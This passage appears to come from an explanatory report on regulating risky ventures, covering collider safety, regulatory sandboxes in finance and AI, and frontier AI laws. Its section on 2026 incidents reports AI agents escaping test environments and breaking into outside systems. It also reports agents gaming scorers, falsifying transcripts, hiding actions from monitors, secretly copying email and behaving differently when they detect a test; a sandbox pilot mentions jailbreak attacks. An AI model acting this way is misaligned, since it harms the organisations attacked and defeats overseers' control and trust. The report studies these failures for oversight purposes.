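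Ord and colleagues also considered whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. They replied that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the risks cancel out.

### What independent arguments add

A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster is one in a billion if either is sound. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail in one case in a million. If the chance of disaster when both fail is still one in a thousand, flawed arguments add a risk of one in a billion. The total risk is then about one in 500 million, compared with about one in a million for a single argument.

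A 2008 paper on the LHC by Mangano and Steven Giddings works roughly in this way, as Ord and colleagues explain:

- Several physical theories predict that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If black holes did not evaporate, cosmic rays would be making them too. The charged ones would stop inside the Earth, which is still here, so a dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge quickly. The paper argues that a black hole that cannot evaporate probably cannot do this either.
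- If stable, neutral black holes existed after all, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

Each argument is a backup in case the earlier ones fail. The third is especially useful because it allows for a large mistake in the theory of black holes and relies on old stars that anyone with a telescope can check. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) came to the same conclusion about black holes, and used results from RHIC, the earlier collider, to strengthen the case against strangelets.

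But arguments about the same physics are rarely independent. Kent notes that the limits from cosmic rays also rely on some theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could undermine both arguments. If the two arguments in the example have a one in 10,000 chance of sharing a flaw, the total risk rises to about one in 10 million, about 50 times what it would be if they were fully independent.

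### Who decided

At RHIC, physicists and administrators developed the criteria for going ahead, and they had no agreed limit to meet. Kent objected that laboratories were letting whichever scientists they happened to consult decide how much risk was acceptable. The reviewers knew the physics better than anyone, but the remark about a comfortable margin shows that they had no special expertise in weighing small chances of enormous harm. By contrast, an offshore operator in Britain must persuade a separate regulator before running a platform that could kill a few hundred people.

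Opponents also went to court, but both colliders ran. A judge in such a case cannot check the physics, and most of the experts who can are in the same field as the people who want to run the experiment. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* argues that the usual methods of risk assessment fail here because the chance that a very low risk estimate is wrong is greater than the estimated risk itself. A judge could still ask who chose the reviewers, what they stood to gain and whether anybody had tried to prove them wrong.

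Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. He also thought Brookhaven could have tested the new physics cautiously before running RHIC in full. Ord and colleagues proposed using two teams, one to estimate the risk and the other to argue that the danger is real. The teams would take turns criticising each other, looking for the flaws that account for most of the remaining risk. Such a review would cost little compared with a collider.

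## Regulatory sandboxes in finance and AI

A finance company can offer a new kind of loan to a few dozen customers, stop if it goes badly and repay anyone who lost money. The risks of a particle collider can't be limited to a few volunteers in this way. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, opened the world's first regulatory sandbox for small trials of new financial products. More than 50 countries have since introduced their own, and several governments now apply the idea to AI.

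### How the British sandbox works

A firm must meet five conditions to enter the FCA's sandbox. It must carry out or support financial business in the UK. Its product must be genuinely new and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm must also need the sandbox and be ready to start testing. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) states that the FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applications in the first two rounds. Nine of the accepted firms never ran a test, in some cases because they could not find the partners they needed.

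Tests run in six-month rounds. Most start-ups receive a *restricted authorisation*, a licence that covers only the activities in the test and caps how much business the firm can do. The FCA can also waive some of its rules, explain how a rule applies to the product, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action. A case officer helps the firm design the test and stays in contact while it runs. Afterwards the firm reports the results and, if it wants to continue, often applies for a full licence.

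Every firm needs a plan for ending its test at any time with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm used its plan in the first year after attracting too few customers. The FCA adds other safeguards to suit the product. Some companies sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back, and the FCA often made them guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. In a trial of automated financial advice, customers received the computer's report at once but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable. This gave a qualified adviser time to catch mistakes before they cost anyone money.

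One company, which the FCA does not name, promised people moving house that it would sell their home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its market value, interest-free. If many homes failed to sell, the company would have to lend a lot of money at once, and customers relying on the loans might lose the houses they were trying to buy. The FCA therefore made the company hold capital beyond the normal requirement to cover the loans it had promised.

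To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the test covered 20 homes worth £300,000 each. The most the company could have to lend is:

20 × £300,000 × 0.95 = £5.7 million.

If the company holds that much, it can keep its promise even if no home sells. Like the FAA's rule that assumes a rocket has already failed, this protection does not depend on knowing the failure rate.

More people wanted the guarantee than the company had expected. The company used their comments to test different prices and chose one that gave customers better value. It also tested whether it could sell homes within 90 days, but a few months of sales are weak evidence of what would happen in a housing crash. Even if all 20 homes in the example had sold on time, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. In a crash, many homes would fail to sell at the same time and for the same reason, and a company with 10,000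 customers with the guarantee could need £2.85 billion.

### What the evaluations measured

According to the FCA's report on the first year, three-quarters of the firms in the first round completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. Around a third of the firms that tested had significantly changed their business model as a result. The FCA took this as early evidence of success but thought it was too soon to judge the effect on competition.

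These figures mostly describe how the firms did. Better evidence about customers comes from a test in which a large firm and a small technology company looked for money that people could afford to move into savings. The customers who took part saved significantly more than a comparable group who did not. The FCA reports few other results with a comparison group.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), the best-known independent evaluation, examines investment in 56 mostly young firms from 2014 to mid-2019. The firms entered the sandbox in five rounds, so the study could compare those already in it with those that entered later. This is fairer than a comparison with rejected applicants, because the FCA eventually judged all 56 good enough to accept.

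After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000 more, than firms still waiting to enter. Their chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. A comparison of 54 of these firms with 158 that never entered, matched on age, industry, location and a few other characteristics, gave almost the same result.

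The 15% is hard to interpret because it depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or in millions of dollars. This happens because firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters, and the researchers dealt with these zeros by taking the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. They report that other methods gave similar results, and the increase in the chance of raising money does not depend on the unit.

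A firm might also apply to the sandbox just as it starts to look for investors, which would make the sandbox seem more effective than it is. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that funding was already rising before firms entered, which makes a gradual build-up unlikely but doesn't rule out this kind of timing.

The sandbox seems to have worked partly as a seal of approval. Smaller and younger firms gained most, and more of the money came from foreign investors and from people investing in the firm for the first time, who would have known least about it. The sandbox also seems to have replaced some expensive legal advice, since firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less. Most of the benefit came in the first year and had faded after about two. The published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024),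 adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents than comparable firms.

None of this measures safety. The 2020 paper says the sandbox was too new for anyone to evaluate its effects on consumer welfare or financial stability. Investors fund firms they expect to be profitable, and a lender that hides its fees may be very profitable. A study of safety would have to follow customers for several years after the tests and compare their losses and complaints with those of people who used similar products from other firms.

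### Criticisms and replies

By the end of 2023 the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 applications to its sandbox, or 27%, according to its *10 Year Anniversary*. Critics object that the regulator is picking winners. Cornelli and colleagues cite a 2018 *Financial Times* article that argued sandboxes could harm consumers and give accepted start-ups an unfair advantage. They also cite Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who worried that regulators would become gatekeepers and slow innovation.

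The FCA can reply that close supervision takes staff, so it has to choose among applicants, and that a rejected firm can still apply for an ordinary licence. But selection also affects what the regulator learns, because firms that have passed the entry checks and know a case officer is watching will probably behave better than firms that later copy their products.

A second worry is that the regulator will get too close to the firms. A case officer who has spent months helping to design a product may find it hard to conclude that nobody should sell it, and stopping a firm it had chosen would embarrass the FCA. The FCA argues that this closeness lets it build in customer protection early and learn about new risks. Closeness could plausibly have both effects. One remedy would be to have different staff decide whether to grant the full licence, much as Britain took responsibility for offshore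 safety away from the department that promoted oil production.

Other critics see sandboxes as disguised deregulation. They have some grounds, since the FCA can waive rules, but its record in the sandbox's first year does not fit the criticism well. The FCA used restricted licences more than any other tool, and firms still had to meet the conditions for their intended business. Several that hoped to sell their own insurance could not meet the requirements for an insurer, so their alternative was to work with an established one. The criticism is more convincing when a sandbox attracts firms mainly by waiving rules.

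### AI sandboxes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days before that moved it to 2 August 2027 (Mondaq, 2026). Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that legislators hurried the amendment through because industry and governments doubted that companies and regulators would be ready for the Act's main obligations.

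Companies can choose whether to enter a sandbox. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that the sandboxes are also open to systems that the Act does not class as high-risk. A company agrees a plan with the national authority and may then develop and test its product for a limited time, if necessary under real-world conditions. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced. The company remains liable for harm to others, but the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

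The sandboxes are also meant to help regulators learn. Authorities must report what they learn and, where relevant, recommend changes to the AI Act, although the Act does not require legislators to follow those recommendations. The European directive on modified crops had no comparable mechanism.

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, April 2026) warned that some national authorities would have more resources than others and that companies might choose the least strict sandbox. The European Commission has since adopted common rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. The Greek business site Newmoney reports that applicants must show that their system is not yet on the market or has changed substantially. Small companies and start-ups can enter for free. Common rules make it harder for countries to attract companies with lax sandboxes, but they do not provide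 the engineers that small authorities lack.

The amended Act also allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most general AI models, to run a sandbox for some of the systems it supervises. Before the amendment passed, the law firm CMS expected this sandbox to open in 2028.

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding Council recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of every kind. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, welcomes it as a "quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". Critics who regard sandboxes as disguised deregulation could object to it in almost the same terms. Whether they would be right depends on how regulators use the results of trials. It is sensible to drop a rule if a trial shows that it protects nobody, but not merely because a trial ended without an accident.

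An early pilot gives some idea of what an AI sandbox can achieve. An Italian start-up had built a large language model assistant that helps companies assess the privacy risks of using personal data. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers tried a standard set of attacks meant to make the assistant ignore its safety restrictions. A significant share of the attacks worked. The developers then added protections, and the assistant resisted more of the attacks in a second test. The organisers included the findings in the pilot's final report.

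The start-up fixed a weakness before selling the product, which is what a sandbox is for. But the paper does not give the success rates, and doing better on attacks the developers already know about does not prove that the assistant will resist new ones. The pilot also did not test whether a national authority could do the regulator's job, because an EU-funded consortium did it instead.

Buscemi and colleagues also acknowledge that a company that helps choose the tests can make its product look safe by leaving out those it would fail. Their software records which tests the company and the testers selected, so a regulator can check for missing ones, but as with offshore safety cases, someone at the regulator still has to know enough to notice them.

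### Britain and the United States

In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would relax particular rules for supervised trials of AI in fields such as healthcare. The government invited evidence until January 2026, including on whether it or individual regulators should run the lab. Ministers suggested that the lab should not be able to relax some protections, such as safety rules and fundamental rights.

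A 2024 Utah law created a state office that can sign agreements with companies, easing particular state rules for a limited time while they test an AI product. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, the company Doctronic can use AI to renew certain routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works without them. Even if they find no mistakes, the error rate could be as high as 1.2%, so the company needs to keep checking after that. The trial is still well designed, because the patients have taken the drug before and the riskiest drugs are excluded.

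The proposed SANDBOX Act could create something closer to a long exemption than to the FCA's small trials. Senator Ted Cruz introduced it in September 2025, and Congress had not passed it by the start of 2026. It would let AI companies ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify federal rules for renewable two-year periods. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they planned to reduce them. But the office is not a safety regulator, and a renewed waiver could last several years and cover a product with millions of users.

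### Which AI products fit

A sandbox protects the public if the organisers can limit the harm a trial could do, stop the trial when something goes wrong, and apply what they learn to the full launch. Some AI products meet these conditions much better than others.

| Trial | Can the organisers limit the harm? | Can they stop it? | Do the lessons carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that renews routine prescriptions | Yes, by restricting the drugs and having doctors check | Yes | Mostly, if the patients and the AI model stay similar |
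| A customer-service agent that pays refunds | Yes, by capping the refunds | Yes | Until the company changes the model or gives the agent new powers |
| A finished frontier model on the developer's own servers | Partly, by admitting few users | Mostly, by cutting off access | Poorly for rare kinds of misuse |
| A frontier model that anyone can download | No | No | Too late to help |
| Training a new frontier model | Only if the isolated test environment holds | Only if the developer notices in time | Uncertain, because the next model may have new abilities |

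The first two trials are similar to the FCA's. For example, a shop could give its refund agent a budget of £5,000, so that the agent could not lose more than that in refunds even if every customer tricked it. The shop would still have to protect customers' personal data, which a refund limit does not protect.

The results of such a trial may not stay valid. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) stresses that EU law treats an AI agent and the model it runs on as separate, and that different companies may supply them. If the model's supplier replaces it, the agent may behave differently even though the shop has changed nothing. Some agents also adapt as they work. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A sandbox could reveal this problem, but a successful six-month trial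 would not solve it.

Frontier models are harder to test in a sandbox because one model has so many uses. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would try to use a model to make a weapon. A trial with 1,000 ordinary users has a 99% chance of including no such person, but a product with 100 million users would have about 1,000 of them. Organisers should hire experts to play the part of these users, but the evidence then comes more from the experts' tests than from the trial with customers. A small trial is still useful for finding common faults, such as bad medical advice.

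Limiting the number of customers does even less to make *training* safe, because a model in training has no customers. The main dangers are that the model learns to do something harmful and acts outside its developer's control, or that somebody steals it. The isolated test environment has to prevent both, and such environments failed several times in 2026. A developer can stop a training run but cannot recall a stolen copy, and no company could hold enough capital to compensate the victims of a worldwide disaster.

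Past training runs also provide limited reassurance, because developers train each new frontier model to get abilities that the last one lacked. Developers can test a model at intervals during training, and they often see abilities improve gradually. Those tests are worth doing, but a regulator could require them without setting up a sandbox.

Entering a regulatory sandbox is voluntary under the EU's AI Act. Most research and development before a system reaches the market falls outside the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models apply whether or not a developer enters a sandbox.

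A frontier developer could still borrow one part of the FCA's method by offering a finished model to a small group of customers through its own servers. An outside regulator would read the incident reports and could order the developer to cut off access. The regulator would need to see the developer's internal test results before any customer had access, because the riskiest part of the work might already be over by then.

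## The AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. No customer was involved. The companies were running the models as *agents*, which can use software tools and work through many steps without a person approving them. These incidents give regulators some real failures to count, though the count may not apply to the next model.

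A developer first trains a model to predict text. The developer then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. During and after training, the developer and outside specialists test what the model can do, often with safeguards switched off to measure its full abilities. Employees may also start using it for work, such as programming. The developer releases the model to the public last, usually with filters that block dangerous requests. A model can therefore have powerful tools for months before it has all its safeguards.

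### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated test environment, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

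OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score from the automatic scorer anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

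OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw part of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a security test, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July, the day before the agents began organising again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on these signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led it to respond earlier. As with the loud bang on Titan, there was evidence before the disaster, but nobody with the authority to stop the work understood it.

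### Breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

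The first search had missed some transcripts, the records of what an agent did. Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth break-in, from January. It also widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. But Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software, had seen plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers restarted it from points in the transcript and made the evidence clearer, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it acted recklessly.

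Both companies had paid less attention to testing than to other work. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had strengthened much of its security in the spring but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners. Test exercises looked harmless because everything in them, including the target, was imaginary.

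### The pauses

Anthropic stopped outside partners' security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, with software that could block an agent's attempt to leave its test environment.

OpenAI stopped all work with the research prototype on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also kept many training and testing jobs for Astra, its next model, on hold until it could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company announced this pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their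 instructions on US government websites during the summer. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a different incident on 20 September, when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* is consistent with a pause starting on that date, since training resumed on 1 October.

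During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. In late October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). After a Starship mishap, the FAA must approve SpaceX's report before the rocket flies again. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so it both set the condition and decided when it had met it.

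### A failure rate from 122 runs

The best data come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented identities to persuade the reviewer to accept it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

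The observed rate is 10/122, or about 8% per run. At that rate, a million similar runs would include about 82,000 with unsanctioned actions. Now suppose that all 122 runs had gone well. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound would be:

3/122 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5% per run.

A perfect result would therefore still have been consistent with nearly 25,000 bad runs in a million.

These figures come from tests whose conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and a setup error made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

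Even within tests, the rate depends heavily on which runs an analyst counts:

| Runs counted | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate | In a million similar runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% | 82,000 |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 209,000 |
| AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 29,000 |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | Up to 7% | Up to 68,000 |
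| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% | 43 |

AISI's overall rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, partly because AISI gave all its agents internet access, while Anthropic's denominator was every run in which a model *could* have reached the internet. AISI also included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. Neither rate is wrong, but an insurer who used one to set a premium for the other kind of run would charge far too much or far too little.

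The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but they were not. One of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined an attack that others had started. An analyst could count this attack as 700 failures or as one. The count matters less than the risk that one agent's discovery can spread to the rest, much as the failure of a shared power supply can disable every pump in a reactor at once.

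### Evidence that can accumulate

There is a good case for treating these incidents as a repeated hazard, because developers run agents in enormous numbers and keep detailed records. They have more data on small failures than any airline has on its near misses, and can count those failures long before a large one occurs. In Anthropic's wider search, an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for a Claude model to examine.

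Unlike crash investigators, developers can also rerun an incident. In one of Anthropic's cases, an internal research model stopped its attack after working out that the target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging in July, but when it later restarted the model many times from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic could therefore learn that the good outcome had been partly luck without waiting for another real break-in.

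Some causes also recur. Agents at both OpenAI and AISI had faced tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. Anthropic and AISI had both relied mainly on checking these tests afterwards instead of monitoring them as they ran. Engineers can write prescriptive rules against such familiar faults, and Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before a test starts that the task is solvable and the test environment is closed. Anthropic also tested one suspected cause by training a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the trained model would attack outside systems to complete its task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly.

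But a count of incidents depends on how thoroughly people search for them. AISI noticed its incident within about three days. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the cases it reported in July, and about seven months to find the one from January. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, a problem investigators don't have with aircraft flight recorders.

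Outside investigators depend on the developer's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But they admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editorial judgements. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These investigations would examine whether particular training runs had taught the behaviour, and could take months.

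### Where the record stops applying

A safety record from earlier models may not apply to a new one. OpenAI's prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work better with other agents. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

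Newer models sometimes behave better than older ones. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But safety training may have harmful side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

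A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, in which case 30% is too high. If a model instead behaved better when it recognised a test, the measured rate would be too low. A model could learn to do this without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to program its cars to cheat in tests. Asking a model whether it is being tested is not a reliable check, since Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not.

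Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that such serious misbehaviour was possible. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Developers can add that test now, but the next failure may come from another untested combination of conditions. Downer's explanation of rare aircraft accidents also applies here, but AI developers replace their models within months instead of keeping their basic designs stable for decades while they learn, as airliner designers did.

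There is also no agreed worst case. The known damage in 2026 was modest compared with that of an oil platform fire, and Anthropic stresses that its models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been given. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks similar losses of control could easily happen in financial markets, and he asks how people could keep power over systems much more capable than themselves. President Trump believes fears about AI are overblown. The incidents don't settle this disagreement, because the number of small break-ins doesn't show how much harm a more capable model could do. Offshore engineers also struggle to estimate the chance of a disaster from the frequency of gas leaks, but they know how many people are on the platform and could be hurt.

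Frontier AI development therefore involves both routine repeated hazards and novel ventures. Running a particular model on similar tasks, with the same tools and safeguards, is a repeated hazard whose failure rate developers can estimate. Training and first testing a model with abilities that no earlier model had is a novel venture. Records from earlier models provide a starting estimate, as records from earlier aircraft do for a new airliner, but somebody has to judge how much the new model differs. A developer that wants to keep relying on its old test results has as much reason to call a change small as Boeing had with the 737 MAX.

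## Frontier AI laws in force and in preparation

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop training in 2026 and when to start again. No frontier AI law in force in Europe or the United States clearly lets an official order a developer to stop a training run.

Most of these laws rely on a *self-written safety plan*, which developers usually call a safety framework. The developer describes how it will look for serious dangers and what it will do about them, and must then follow that plan. The plan resembles a British offshore safety case, except that no regulator has to accept it before work begins. The laws also have disclosure rules, which require the developer to report information such as test results and accidents to the public or an official. Prescriptive rules mostly concern paperwork, such as how many hours a developer has to report an incident.

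### The European Union

Most of the EU's AI Act concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, generating intimate images of people without their consent. Other uses, such as marking exams or sorting job applications, count as high-risk. A frontier model has no single use, so the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

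The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties are outcome-based, but they set no limit comparable to the one-in-a-billion limit for airliners. An official code of practice from 2025 supplies more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show compliance by signing the code, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. They must also send the office a report on each model before launch. This is not screening, because developers set their own level of acceptable risk and don't have to wait for approval.

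Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall a model, although a recall could not reach copies that people had already downloaded. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. In Huber's terms this regime is standard-setting, because the model stays on sale until the regulator objects.

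The Act is weakest before launch because it largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, even though under the code developers are meant to begin assessing risks during training. A model that a company uses only internally may never come under these duties.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model. They must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law prescribes no particular standards, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, so a developer could comply by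 publishing a weak plan and following it.

The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as such a failure. The law also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague and commit to little, because such frameworks are harder to violate.

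SB 53 regulates companies' internal use of their models more extensively than the AI Act does. The framework must cover internal deployment, and large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to life.

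The public will see little of this directly, because the California Legislature exempted the incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests. The law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, lets officials pass incident reports to legislators, the governor or federal agencies after considering trade secrets and security. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the emergency office must also report to the Legislature once a year, starting on 1 January 2027. Confidentiality may encourage honest reports, as it does when pilots write to NASA. But NASA shares the lessons with other pilots, and a yearly summary would be slow to warn developers who replace their models within months.

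New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how legislators replaced much of the original text with California's, including the definition of covered models. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

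New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. That power may matter more than the short deadline, because the office could tighten or clarify its rules without waiting for legislation, just as NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA. But the New York Law Journal (2025) says the regulator's powers are narrower than the bill's sponsors had hoped, and it calls the $1 million fine for a first violation "modest". Members of the public cannot sue under the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office can accept federal incident-reporting rules as an alternative to its own, as the law firm Davis Polk explains.

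New York requires a large developer to file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a form that gives the company's contact details and owners. This is registration rather than screening, since nobody has to judge whether the model is safe.

Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Auditors can check whether a company did what it promised, which neither California nor New York can easily do from published documents. But passing an audit means little if the company's promises were vague.

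### How much the safety plans promise

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the AI risk organisation SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two more researchers then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

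The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several companies also judged their risks relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own plan.

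All 12 scored 10% or less on committing to a process for finding kinds of danger that nobody had listed. This is the most worrying gap for a novel venture, because a company that tests only for known dangers may learn a lot about weapons and hacking and still miss agents that organise themselves during an evaluation.

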